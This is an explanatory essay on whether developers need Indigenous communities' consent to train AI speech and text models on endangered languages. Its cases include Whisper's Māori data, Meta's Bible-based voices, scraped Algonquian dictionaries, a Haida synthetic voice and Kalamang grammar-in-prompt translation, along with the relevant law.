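# Consent and representation when AI models speak in endangered languages

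## Endangered languages, language models and the question of consent

A language is endangered when it risks losing its last speakers because too few children are learning it. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearly half of the roughly 7,000 documented languages are endangered. Developers now build programs that write, translate and speak in some of these languages. The programs require texts and recordings, which developers have often taken without asking the people who wrote or spoke them. This has led to a dispute over whether a developer needs the agreement of a language's community, who could give it, and what it would cover.

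### How languages lose their speakers

In UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), an expert group gave a working definition of an endangered language as one whose speakers stop using it, or use it in fewer and fewer settings, and stop passing it on to their children. The group graded languages from 5 (safe) to 0 (extinct). At grade 3, children no longer learn the language at home as their mother tongue, though their parents may still speak it to them. At grade 1, the youngest speakers are of the great-grandparents' generation and often remember only part of the language. Even a language with many thousands of speakers can be endangered if no children are learning it.

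The group listed military, economic, religious and educational subjugation among the causes, along with speakers' own low opinion of their language, which it attributed largely to the same outside pressures. Bromham and colleagues tested 51 possible predictors on 6,511 languages. Languages that bordered more others were on average less endangered, so contact with neighbouring languages did no harm by itself. Denser roads and more years of schooling were both associated with greater endangerment. The analysis cannot show how schools do the damage, because it uses national averages for schooling and explains about a third of the variation between languages.

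The Waitangi Tribunal (1986), which hears Māori claims against the Crown, took testimony from elders who had started school speaking only te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of Aotearoa New Zealand. Teachers forbade the language even in the playground and punished children who used it. Sir James Henare, a former commander of the Māori Battalion, described being sent into the bush to cut a vine for his own punishment. Education officials maintained that there had been no official policy. Henare answered that, in that case, there had been "an extremely effective gentlemen's agreement". Dover Samuels, later Minister of Māori Affairs, was treated the same way in the 1940s, and in RNZ's *Māori beaten for using te reo deserve apology* (2025) he was still asking for a formal apology to the children. The government replied that, in settlements with particular Māori groups, it had acknowledged and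 apologised for failing to protect the language.

The beatings had their lasting effect a generation later, when many of the punished children, who had grown up bilingual, raised their own children in English to spare them the same treatment. Migration to the cities and English-language broadcasting also encouraged the shift to English. The linguist Bruce Biggs told the Tribunal that 90% of Māori schoolchildren could speak the language in 1913, 26% in 1953 and under 5% in 1975. In one sense Māori parents chose English, but they did so after the state had punished children for speaking Māori.

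### Revitalization, and where te reo Māori stands

Language revitalization is organised work to bring a declining language back into daily use by teaching, recording and publishing. According to UNESCO's group, communities ask outside specialists for teacher training, help for speakers who want to write and archive their own language, changes to language and school policy, and better living conditions. The best-known Māori effort is the kōhanga reo, a preschool where adults speak only Māori. The first opened in 1982. The Waitangi Tribunal reported that three years later there were 416, with more than 6,000 children, and that parents paid fees and helped run them.

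Community immersion seems to matter more than lessons. *He Ara Poutama mō te reo Māori* (Nicholson Consulting & Kōtātā Insight, 2021) projects that adding 5,000 families a year to community immersion programmes would produce 46,000 more fluent speakers by 2040, while teaching Māori to an extra 30,000 pupils a year in mainstream schools would produce 1,100. These projections depend on the model's assumptions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest judging any AI tool offered to a community by whether it increases the time people spend using the language with one another.

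*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, gives about 71,000 highly proficient speakers of te reo Māori in 2024 and 190,000 people who can hold a conversation. The first figure matches the forecasters' estimate for June 2021, which included anyone who spoke the language at least "fairly well", so it is safer to treat it as a modelled number than as a head count. The 2023 census found 213,849 people who could converse, the highest total yet and 4.3% of the population, according to the *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* from Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the country's Māori Language Commission.

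The trend for te reo Māori is harder to judge. The share of Māori who can hold a conversation in te reo Māori fell from 24.8% in 2001 to 20.5% in 2023. Yet *Economic value of te reo Māori* (Reid, Dixon and colleagues, 2026) found a growing group of highly proficient speakers aged 15 to 34, which it connects with Māori-medium schooling and Māori media. The language is still far better placed than most endangered languages. Australia had more than 250 Indigenous languages before colonisation. Just over 120 are in use or under revival today, and more than 90% of those are endangered, according to *It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024).

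### What a model takes from a corpus

A corpus is a collection of texts or recordings in a language, used for study or for training a model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. In rough outline, training software cuts the text into short pieces and has the program assign a probability to every piece that might come next. The software then adjusts the model weights, the numbers inside the program, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. After billions of such adjustments, the weights hold much of the corpus's spelling, grammar, facts and style. To write, the program picks a probable next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

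A dedicated translation system learns in much the same way from paired sentences, using the sentence in the first language to predict the one in the second. Speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text, needs audio with matching transcripts. Duncan and colleagues, who work at a tribal radio station, used nearly 400 hours of labelled speech from volunteers for their first Māori recogniser. Speech synthesis turns text into audio and can copy a particular person's voice.

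Few small languages have enough material to train a large model from scratch, so developers usually fine-tune an existing one. They start with a model already trained on a great deal of English and perhaps a hundred other languages, then train it further on whatever material is available in the small language.

Each text has more influence on a model when the corpus is small. A 50,000-word book is one part in twenty million of a trillion-word English corpus, where its oddities have little effect, but it is a twentieth of a million-word corpus. A model trained on the smaller corpus can treat a missionary translator's mistakes or one valley's dialect as standard for the language. Developers often repeat small collections many times in training to increase their influence, which also makes the model more likely to reproduce passages word for word.

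Few people can check a model's output in an endangered language. A company that releases a model with bad French will soon hear about it from customers. For a language at UNESCO's grade 1, the only competent reviewers may be a handful of very old people whose time teachers and linguists also want.

Deleting speakers' names from a speech dataset does little to protect their privacy if anyone from the district can recognise them. The Māori part of FLEURS, a public dataset for testing speech systems, appears to contain only four speakers, and Duncan and colleagues judged that two of them pronounce the language poorly. They built their own test set, but its most important part also relies on four voices, those of native speakers born before 1930. A written family story can be just as easy to trace through the places and relatives it mentions.

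### The trouble with "low-resource"

Computer scientists usually call a language with too little data to train and test a model "low-resource". Some speakers dislike the term. Mahelona (2022), who works at a Māori radio station, wrote in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that "it's insulting to call a language community low resource" while native speakers are still alive. He prefers "under-resourced". Cooper and colleagues say "under-served", which places the failing with technologists rather than the language. Usage varies even among critics. Mahelona also co-wrote *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, whose subtitle calls Māori a "low-resource, Indigenous language".

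The objection is about more than manners. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, argued against placing all languages on one scale of resources, with English near the top and existing methods eventually extended to the rest. Bird argued that standardised, local and contact languages serve different purposes for their speakers, so the same technology will not suit them all. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) asks researchers to specify which resource is low. Cherokee rates well for digital resources but is endangered, and gathering more data from its few speakers may do nothing for them. Latin has hardly any speakers but ample text for machine translation. *The Zeno's Paradox* and *ABAQUS* (2026), an index that scores languages on six kinds of resource, both distinguish endangerment from a shortage of data. *ABAQUS* also repeats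 an earlier warning that endangered languages differ in urgency and in the revival strategies they need.

The label matters for consent because it implies that a language's problem is missing data. If so, the solution is to collect data, and a community that declines to provide any seems to be blocking efforts to help it.

### Four ideas about who governs language data

Speakers were asking for a say in research long before language models existed. UNESCO's group recorded in 2003 that speakers wanted informed consent, a power of veto, and a role in deciding how researchers share the results. Four ideas now make that demand more specific, though whom they bind is a separate question.

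Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them and from them, including language data. Under this principle, a model builder needs the people's consent as well as a licence from the copyright holder. If a church archive holds the rights to a set of recorded hymns, for example, the builder would need permission from both the archive and the people. The First Peoples' Cultural Council in British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project take this position in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, a 2026 guidance note written with Pine. They urge communities to ask companies how they obtain consent from both copyright holders and Indigenous peoples.

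Free, prior and informed consent is agreement given without pressure, before the act, by people who understand what they are agreeing to. A builder would have to explain before training starts that a company cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them. "Free" is the hardest of the three conditions to meet. A school that can get a transcription tool only by surrendering its recordings has a choice, but it chooses under pressure, as did the Māori parents who gave up speaking Māori at home. The guidance note adds a fourth condition, "continued", so that agreement at the start of a project would not cover everything that came after.

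The CARE principles, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under collective benefit, a builder who trains a speech recogniser on a community's tapes would owe the community something it can use, such as a way to search those tapes, and a research paper would not count. Cooper and colleagues compared CARE with Māori and Australian statements of principle and found the same concerns in all of them: respect, lasting relationships, shared control and a fair division of benefits.

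The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada developed OCAP, the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession of their data. Possession, the most concrete of these, would require the model's builder to keep the recordings, and on a strict reading the trained weights too, on machines that the First Nation controls. Pine and the two organisations go further and want community collaborators to own both the data and the models outright.

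### Two questions and three risks

Does training a model on a community's language need the community's consent? And does generating text or speech in that language need consent separately?

Consent to training and consent to generation are separate questions, and the answers can differ. Training happens out of sight and is hard to undo, because deleting a recording does not remove its effect on the model's weights. Generation happens repeatedly, often in public, and produces sentences that nobody in the community has ever said. Elders might welcome a speech recogniser that transcribes their archive but refuse synthetic speech in a dead relative's voice, which communities have already raised as a concern, according to the guidance note. Others might consider training on published text no worse than reading it, but object when the model generates a new prayer. The note calls for consent before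 anyone distributes training data, models or synthesised speech, so a recording form signed decades ago would not be enough.

The case against a veto is also serious, and part of it comes from the same UNESCO document that reported the demand for one. The expert group called the loss of any language a loss for all humanity, and held that a language past saving still deserves the fullest possible record. If that is right, outsiders have some stake in what happens to a language, and people who had no part in a refusal lose something by it. The community can lose something too. Cooper and colleagues describe a continuing tension for Indigenous communities between keeping sovereignty over language data and using technology that might help revive the language.

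Those possible gains come with three risks. The first is misrepresentation, where the model gets the grammar wrong, makes up words or gives a false account of the culture, and learners cannot tell. The second is that readers assume the model speaks for the community, as they might if a government notice appeared in confident Māori that no Māori person had written or approved. The third is benefit capture, where outsiders take most of the money, credit or control that comes from a community's language data. Better accuracy would reduce only the first risk and could well worsen the other two, because fluent output is easier to mistake for a community's own voice and easier to sell.

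## How endangered-language material gets into a model

Developers have obtained material in endangered languages by copying it from the web, reusing Bible recordings, extracting the contents of dictionaries and archives, and paying speakers. A user can also give a model material without training it, by pasting a grammar book into the prompt. Usually someone had agreed to some use of the material. For example, a speaker had agreed to read scripture aloud, or an elder had recorded phrases for learners, sometimes decades before anyone could have asked about AI.

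### Web scraping: Whisper and the Māori recordings

On 21 September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that transcribes dozens of languages and translates them into English. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, of which 1,381 hours (0.2%) were Māori. That is more than three times what Te Hiku Media, the radio station where Duncan and Mahelona work, had for its own first recogniser.

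OpenAI's team collected audio that already had a transcript online, cut it into 30-second pieces and trained the model to predict the transcript from the sound. Software did most of the selection, discarding duplicates, transcripts that looked machine-made (for example, because they had no commas), and pairs in which the speech and transcript were in different languages. However, the team kept mismatched pairs with English transcripts as examples of translation. People then inspected the larger sources with high error rates. The account of this processing is fairly detailed, but it mentions no check on licences or speakers' permission and does not name the websites.

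Software identified the language of each recording, so the 1,381 hours are those it labelled as Māori. Because OpenAI never released Whisper's training data, nobody outside the company can check how much of this audio was good Māori, or Māori at all. *OLMoASR* (2025), an attempt to study this kind of training openly, had to use its own collection instead.

For the same reason, it is hard to say what anyone had agreed to. The people who put the recordings online presumably wanted others to hear them, but there is little public evidence of anything more. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected on Te Hiku's behalf in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. Willison (2023), a blogger who linked to the post, picked out its main questions: where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something new from it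 and release it openly. Each question concerns a different permission. For example, a radio station might let the public stream an interview without having the right to license the elder's voice for other purposes.

OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told the reporter that generative AI could "absolutely assist" language revitalization, but he complained about who makes the decisions. Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, and Jones said that "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori". OpenAI could have known that Māori would want a say. OpenLearn's *Cultural Case Study* notes that a set of Māori data sovereignty principles had been public since 2018.

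Te Hiku also tested Whisper by fine-tuning it on Māori and New Zealand English recordings that it manages under its own licence. This significantly lowered the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken), according to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the post. The fine-tuned model also supplied punctuation. Te Hiku still said it would not deploy such a model, because of how OpenAI had obtained the data and the harm that outsiders' tools might do to the language.

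Te Hiku had already trained its own speech recogniser from scratch on its own recordings. Duncan and colleagues wrote that data sovereignty obliged them to use only data collected with proper permission. The recogniser has about 120 million weights, against 1,550 million in the largest Whisper models, and its word error rate fell from 27% in the first version to 10% by 2024. A broadcaster can evidently get a usable tool from recordings it has permission to use, but Te Hiku has an unusually large archive and state research funding, and most endangered languages have neither.

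The dispute then reached Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In a public thread there titled *Māori language governance & removal*, the user mmitchell proposed that the maintainers work with Māori to decide how others could use their data, and that they retrain and re-release Whisper without the Māori language. Another user replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because only OpenAI held the training data, and suggested a workaround. Whisper begins each transcript by predicting a marker for the language, and setting the probability of the Māori marker to zero prevents the model from predicting it.

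That would stop one kind of output on one user's computer, but it would not change the weights, and other users could leave the setting alone. Mahelona then joined the thread and wrote that Te Hiku wanted to know "what data was used," where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it. He explained that Te Hiku was not asking for access to the data. The reply referred him to a paper about FLEURS, the public test set, which OpenAI had used to evaluate Whisper but not to train it.

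### Bible recordings and Meta's synthetic voices

For many small languages, the longest recording with a matching text is a reading of the Bible. *MaSS* (2019), a research corpus built from such readings, describes the recording process at Faith Comes By Hearing, a New Mexico nonprofit that offered audio Bibles in 1,294 languages at the time. Only native speakers take part, each recording has one to twenty-five voices, and the producers may add background music after talking to the community.

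Meta used recorded readings of the New Testament for its Massively Multilingual Speech project. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team took the texts and recordings from Faith Comes By Hearing and two other Bible sites. A single chapter could last 43 minutes, too long to train on directly, so the team used software to match each verse to its part of the recording. This produced 44,700 hours of speech with matching text in 1,107 languages. The team used it to train a speech recogniser covering all the languages and a speech synthesiser for each one, then released the models for anyone to download.

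Almost every recording had a single reader. This helps speech synthesis because the model learns one consistent voice, but it also means the model may sound like an identifiable person. Meta's *Introducing speech-to-text, text-to-speech, and more for 1,100+ languages* (2023) mentions that some of the project's languages, such as Tatuyo, have only a few hundred speakers. Speakers of such a language would probably recognise the reader.

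In June 2026, the First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine accused Meta of taking the recordings "in apparent violation" of the provider's terms. They said the models include voices in four Indigenous languages of Canada, and that Meta released the models without the recorded speakers' knowledge or permission.

Faith Comes By Hearing's *API License Agreement*, last modified in April 2021, makes the first accusation plausible. It lets developers use the organisation's programming interface only to build apps for reading or hearing the Bible. The content is for personal, non-commercial use, and any other use needs further consent. Training a public speech model falls well outside those terms. However, the agreement binds only developers who use this interface, and it allows for separate deals with particular partners. Pratap and colleagues wrote only that they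 obtained the data from the three sites. A breach looks likely, but they could have had a private arrangement.

The accusation about the speakers is harder to test, because only Meta, the provider and the readers know who was told what. The ethics section of the Meta paper suggests that the team considered consent only in the sense of whether the text was too sacred to use. It reports that the team consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. It also notes that followers of other religions might feel differently about their own scriptures. The section does not mention the people who read the text aloud.

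Pine and the two organisations also claim that Meta's researchers reported that they had consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers before the release. The ethics section of the 2023 version contains no such statement. When the team checked whether its recognisers overused religious words, however, it could not find speakers of most of the languages involved, so it identified those words statistically. The people who rated the synthetic voices had to know the language they were hearing only if it was English.

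Meta's 2023 announcement came three years before the accusation and offers only a partial defence. In it, Meta called the recordings "publicly available" and said it hoped the models would help preserve linguistic diversity. Pratap and colleagues add that researchers had long used the New Testament in this way, and that an earlier academic project had already built synthetic voices in 699 languages from similar sources. Given this precedent, nobody at Meta may have thought to ask the readers for consent, but the precedent does not mean they gave it. They had agreed to record scripture for other people to hear. A synthetic voice built from a recording can be made to say anything, including things the reader would consider blasphemous.

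### Dictionaries and archives

A good dictionary is unusually valuable to a developer because its entries often come with example sentences translated into one or two other languages, and translation systems train on sentences paired this way. The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project has spent more than twenty years building such dictionaries with Indigenous groups in Canada, and it supports twelve of them. It has described three encounters in 2023 with outsiders who wanted its data.

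The most serious case involved a computer science professor working on machine translation. Several Indigenous organisations and scholars had already told the professor that they were not interested. In March 2023 the professor's students asked the project for the complete database of one language, and the project told them they needed the language group's permission. The students extracted the dictionary's trilingual example sentences anyway, although the site does not offer these to the public as a set, and used them in machine-learning experiments. That October they presented a paper at a conference and described the work as a collaboration with the Indigenous group. One of the dictionary's Indigenous co-editors was at the conference and noticed. The organisations and the dictionary's four editors then demanded in writing that the researchers delete every copy of the data and stop using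 the word "collaboration".

The project has kept the professor anonymous, so only the project's account is public. If that account is right, this case is clearer than Whisper's, because the researchers asked first, learned whose permission they needed and went ahead without it.

The episode also affected researchers who asked for permission. Between July and October 2023, a group of European linguists asked the same project whether they could scrape the site and use its verb guides and a historical dictionary to study how word forms change. They wanted to include Algonquian languages because their earlier research had mostly covered Indo-European ones. They explained their plans and drafted a restrictive agreement on how they would use the data. The Indigenous group, having just learned what the computer scientists had done, refused. The linguists accepted the refusal and left Algonquian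 languages out of their study.

In the third case, an Indigenous institution gave legal consent by signing a contract, but it did not understand what it was consenting to. A web design company had offered to improve the look of the institution's collection of oral stories. The person who signed for the institution knew how the site looked but not how its database worked. The company copied the text, audio and video from the public pages, rebuilt the database with many mistakes and moved it to a commercial server on terms that nobody at the project knows. The project estimates that a proper update would have cost about a tenth of the fee.

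The project has since halted some of its work on open access and on making its data easier to search, and has posted notices that prohibit data mining. The first draft of the notices prohibited mining "without permission", but the staff dropped that phrase when they realised they had no time to handle requests. A blanket ban takes less work than a system of consent, so a small project may have to choose the ban even if some of its partners would have welcomed some of the requests.

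Careful selection offers an archive little protection against scraping. DAILP, the Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence, publishes Cherokee documents for learners, speakers and scholars to read and interpret together. According to DAILP's *Culturally Sensitive Information*, community members select and approve everything it publishes and decide what to leave untranslated. These decisions are about what human readers may see, but a scraping program copies whatever is on the public pages, regardless of why the community published it.

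*Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), an article about the archive, treats this as a problem for every digital archive and open-source project and links it to the older practice of extracting language data from communities. The Cherokee Nation had already convened a task force on AI, data sovereignty and cyber security in late 2024, according to UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025).

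Even a team that tries to do everything properly can find it hard to get consent for old recordings. Alper, Basu and colleagues (2025, *Towards low-resource text-to-speech generation for Indigenous Pacific Northwest languages*) built a prototype synthetic voice for Haida, a language of Alaska and British Columbia with fewer than ten fluent speakers. They wanted learners to hear correct pronunciation when no elder was available. They used about 30 minutes of phrases that one fluent speaker, Áljuhl (Erma Lawrence), had recorded, mostly in 1974. A linguist had later put the recordings on a public website.

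Áljuhl had died, so the team, which includes Haida scholars, asked her immediate family for permission. The family gave it orally, for educational use, and the team kept them informed. The researchers were still seeking permission from the linguist who runs the website, and they have not released the model. They acknowledge that they started the project without a request from the community, and that there is no settled standard for using archive recordings this way.

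Their first version sounded like Áljuhl. To disguise her voice, they ran about 50 of the recordings through a commercial voice changer and added the results to the training data. The voice changer often damaged the consonants, which spoiled the pronunciation the tool was supposed to teach. For example, it turned *sg̱íw*, an edible seaweed, into *spíw*, which is not a Haida word. The processing also sent her voice through software from two outside companies, and it is not obvious that permission for educational use covers that.

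### Paying speakers to record

Meta took a partly different approach with Omnilingual ASR, a family of speech recognisers for more than 1,600 languages that it released in November 2025. It used existing public datasets, but for languages with little or no presence online, it worked with local organisations that recruited native speakers and paid them to record. It also worked with groups that already collected speech from volunteers and communities, including Mozilla's Common Voice.

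This is an improvement on the Bible recordings. The speakers knew they were being recorded for speech technology and could say no. Those who agreed received some money, and a local organisation was there to answer questions in a language they understood.

The speakers' consent has limits. Meta published a collection of recordings in roughly 350 languages under a copyright licence that lets anyone reuse them for any purpose if they give credit. A speaker who wanted to help a phone understand the language may not have expected a stranger to build a synthetic voice from the same recording, but the licence permits it. Payment also complicates the "free" in free, prior and informed consent, because a fee that looks modest to Meta may be hard to refuse in a poor district. And each speaker agreed as an individual, which leaves open whether a few dozen paid speakers have standing to consent for a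 whole language community.

### A grammar book in the prompt

All of these routes end in training, but a model can also use a language that barely appears in its training data if a user includes a description of that language in the prompt, the text the model receives with a request. The model predicts each word of its answer from everything in the prompt, so a dictionary entry or a translated sentence near the start can influence a translation at the end. This does not change the model's weights, so if the user starts again without the description, the model can use the language no better than before.

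The best-known test of this used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models a word list, a set of translated sentences and material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, then asked them to translate between Kalamang and English in both directions. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

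The models of 2023 could take in only part of the grammar book at a time. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. That learner had learned the language from a book and was still well short of a speaker's level.

Later work changed the explanation of these results. In 2024, Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's example sentences from its explanations of grammar in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Almost all of the improvement came from the examples, and very little from the explanations, which are the linguist's own contribution. They also got comparable results by fine-tuning a conventional translation model on the translated sentences.

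This matters for consent because the example sentences in a field grammar generally come from the speakers. A linguist records what they say and chooses the sentences that illustrate a point. The Kalamang grammar has an open licence, so anyone may reuse it with credit. That licence settles permission with the author and publisher, but not necessarily with the speakers. They worked with a linguist to describe their language, and their own sentences turned out to be the most useful part of the grammar for a machine.

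An agreement that deals only with training would not cover material that users put in prompts. Even if a community persuaded every AI company to leave its language out of their training data, and the companies kept their promise, anyone with a copy of the grammar could still paste it into a chatbot and ask for a story, a sermon or a school worksheet in the language. The company might never know. Users can do something similar with speech, since Omnilingual ASR can make a usable attempt at transcribing a language outside its training data when given a handful of recordings with transcripts. A community that wants a say over these uses would have to set terms for the people who use its books and recordings as well as for AI companies, and those terms would have to mention prompts.

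## Who can give consent for a language

In 2018 Lionbridge, an American translation company, began offering Māori academics and radio groups US$45 an hour for recordings of te reo Māori. Te Hiku Media turned the offer down, as Spano and Zhang (2025) report in *Indigenous data sovereignty in intangible cultural heritage governance*. If one of the academics had accepted, Lionbridge would have had permission from a willing, paid adult, but supporters of community governance think it would still have needed someone else's agreement. Community governance is the standing power of a language community's own bodies to decide how others use its language data and models.

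### The argument for collective consent

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Many people make and keep a language, over many generations.
2. Governments, churches and schools suppressed many of the languages that are now endangered, and this left a debt to the people who spoke them.
3. When a model misuses a language, the harm falls on the whole group, including people who never agreed to anything.
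4. So one speaker's permission is not enough. A developer also needs the agreement of a body that the group recognises.

Speakers make a language together, but that does not by itself give them the right to refuse. English speakers made English together too, and hardly anyone thinks OpenAI needed their permission. The linguist Jane Simpson gave a stronger argument in a reply to readers of *Sovereignty over languages and land* (2006), a post on the blog of PARADISEC, an Australian archive of recordings. Simpson explained that in some societies people inherit the right to speak for a language from their parents, along with rights to particular land, stories and songs. Someone who learned to speak Warumungu, an Australian language, really well would still be an outsider unless a Warumungu family properly adopted them. Where such a rule exists, the right to refuse rests on the community's own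 law, and English has nothing like it. But not every community has this rule, so a developer has to find out what each community's rule is.

There is good historical evidence for the debt. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, argue that so-called low-resource languages "have been made resource-poor" by centuries of marginalisation. Teachers punished Māori children for speaking Māori, which fits that description. It is less clear who owes the debt. The New Zealand government plainly does, but OpenAI did not exist at the time. A government could also repay it by funding schools and broadcasters, without giving anyone control over software. The premise is better based on how suppression worked than on inherited guilt. Outsiders decided when and where people could use their language, and a company that makes such decisions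 alone repeats part of that, however good its intentions.

The argument rests mostly on the premise about harm. A recording of one person can reveal relatives' affairs or a story that belongs to another family. The lawyer Janke (2026) argues in *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World* that writers who handle Indigenous material have protocols to follow, and that using AI to produce the text compromises those protocols. Still, individuals change their languages all the time without asking permission, as when novelists invent words or teenagers ignore the grammar. A model differs from a novelist mainly because it works at a larger scale and nobody can recall its weights once they are public. Supporters of the premise less often mention that the whole group also loses if a useful tool never gets built.

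Together, the premises show that one speaker cannot give consent for everyone else, but not who can. They also support a stronger claim over some uses than others. A speaker can surely license her own diary, but her permission does not cover another clan's song or a product that a company sells as the official assistant for the language.

### What the law requires

The closest thing to a worldwide rule is the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). Article 13 gives Indigenous peoples the right to revive and use their languages, oral traditions and literatures, and to pass them on to their descendants. Article 31 gives them the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, their traditional knowledge and their intellectual property over both. Article 11 requires states to provide redress, which may include returning the property,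 when someone has taken a people's cultural, intellectual, religious or spiritual property without free, prior and informed consent or in violation of the people's own laws and customs.

Article 31 uses the word "control", but its long list of examples includes oral traditions and literatures and omits languages. Article 13 covers languages but does not mention control. A people therefore has a clearer claim to a recorded story than to the grammar and vocabulary a model learns from it. Supporters of community governance can reply that the list only gives examples and that a language is obviously part of a people's heritage.

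A bigger problem for communities is that these duties fall on states. The Declaration is not a treaty, and a community cannot sue a company for breaching it unless a country has written it into law. *CultureStrong Platforms* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026) traces how governments have responded to it. The Declaration passed with 144 votes. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. Canada has passed a law to implement it. Australia has not, though its government is planning separate legislation on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. A newer agreement on technology, the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, had no protections for Indigenous data, Miacel Spotted Elk reported for Grist in August 2025.

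Māori have a separate claim under the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The Māori text guarantees the chiefs' authority over their taonga, or treasures. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal accepted that the Māori language is a taonga that the Crown must protect, and Parliament made it an official language the next year. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data and AI, cites a later Tribunal report for the view that Māori data, including data about the language, is also a taonga and subject to Māori governance. But the Treaty binds the Crown and not OpenAI, and the Tribunal mostly makes recommendations. *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance* (Taiuru, 2025) notes that the government's AI strategy mentions neither the Treaty nor Māori data sovereignty.

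Copyright does bind companies, but it protects particular texts and recordings, not the language they are in. The lawyer Brad Newberg told Robertson, for the Verge article *Can you own a language?*, that under American law the words in a dictionary are facts, which nobody can copyright. Copying the dictionary's example sentences or a grammar's explanations is riskier.

From a community's point of view, copyright can also protect the wrong person. It requires a work in fixed form and an identifiable author, so a story that generations have told aloud usually has no protection. Spano and Zhang explain that an outsider who records the story may become the author of that recording. A company could license the tape from a dead linguist's heirs and comply fully with copyright law without ever speaking to the storyteller's family. Copyright would also protect the company's finished software.

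A company must therefore respect copyright, the contracts and terms of use it has accepted, and any laws on privacy or the use of people's voices that apply where it operates. It generally has no legal duty to ask a people before training on their language. The CARE principles and OCAP bind a developer only if it agrees to follow them, or if a funder, university or customer requires it to.

### Mapudungun and Microsoft

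Indigenous peoples were trying to establish such a duty long before chatbots were widely known. In August 2005 the Mapuche leader Aucán Huilcamán announced that he would sue Microsoft over its plan to release a version of Windows XP in Mapudungun. About 400,000 people spoke the language, in southern Chile and Argentina. OhmyNews quoted him calling the plan "intellectual piracy" and saying about the language, "it is up to us to decide what we do with it". Mapuche elders met and agreed on a letter to Bill Gates. They accepted that the software might help the language develop, but objected that nobody had consulted the Mapuche Nation.

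Gates did not reply. Microsoft launched the software in October 2006 under an agreement with Chile's education ministry. According to Intercontinental Cry, the company said it wanted to help Mapuche people embrace the digital age. Long (2006) wrote in the Reuters article *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft* that the case raised the question of whether anyone can own the language they speak. On 23 November an appeals court in Temuco agreed to hear the complaint, but the case is not known to have produced any ruling that a people owns its language.

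The Mapuche may have wanted recognition and consultation more than property in the western sense, as a blogger guessed in PARADISEC's *When language met law* (2006). The elders conceded in their letter that the software could do some good, which supports this reading. A duty to consult would have required Microsoft to hold some meetings and perhaps change some of the vocabulary, whereas a property right would have let Mapuche leaders stop the software altogether. But Huilcamán sometimes asked for the stronger power, as when he said that speakers should decide whether Mapudungun appeared on the web at all.

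It is also unclear how many Mapuche he spoke for. In a mailing list message, *MS & Mapuche conflict re localized Windows*, Don Osborn wondered whether the objection came from the speaker community or only from "some influential parts of it". A reader of Simpson's post guessed that Microsoft had hired at least one native speaker as a translator, and asked how anybody could have rights over a person speaking their own language. If the guess was right, Microsoft had what Lionbridge wanted from the Māori academics, and the dispute was about whether that was enough.

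Mapudungun has since gone online with less trouble. Janke and colleagues report that Wikimedia Chile works with Mapuche communities to add the language to Wikipedia's sister projects and encourages speakers to take part.

### Palawa kani and Wikipedia

Between six and twelve Aboriginal languages of Tasmania disappeared after British colonisation, leaving fragments and recordings of one speaker. Aboriginal people in Tasmania have used what survived to build one composite language, palawa kani, which the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre manages and teaches. In July 2012 the Centre asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, to remove the English article about the language. According to Computerworld's *Monkey selfie, aboriginal language among Wikipedia copyright takedown requests*, the Foundation said it understood the Centre to be claiming copyright over the entire language,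 and refused because such a claim "would have chilled free speech" and harmed research and education.

The Centre's language coordinator, Annie Reynolds, also said that most of the article was incorrect, that some of it came from the Centre's own materials, and that nobody had asked permission (Global Voices, *The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language*, 2017). She wanted the language kept from outsiders "until Aborigines themselves are familiar and competent with it".

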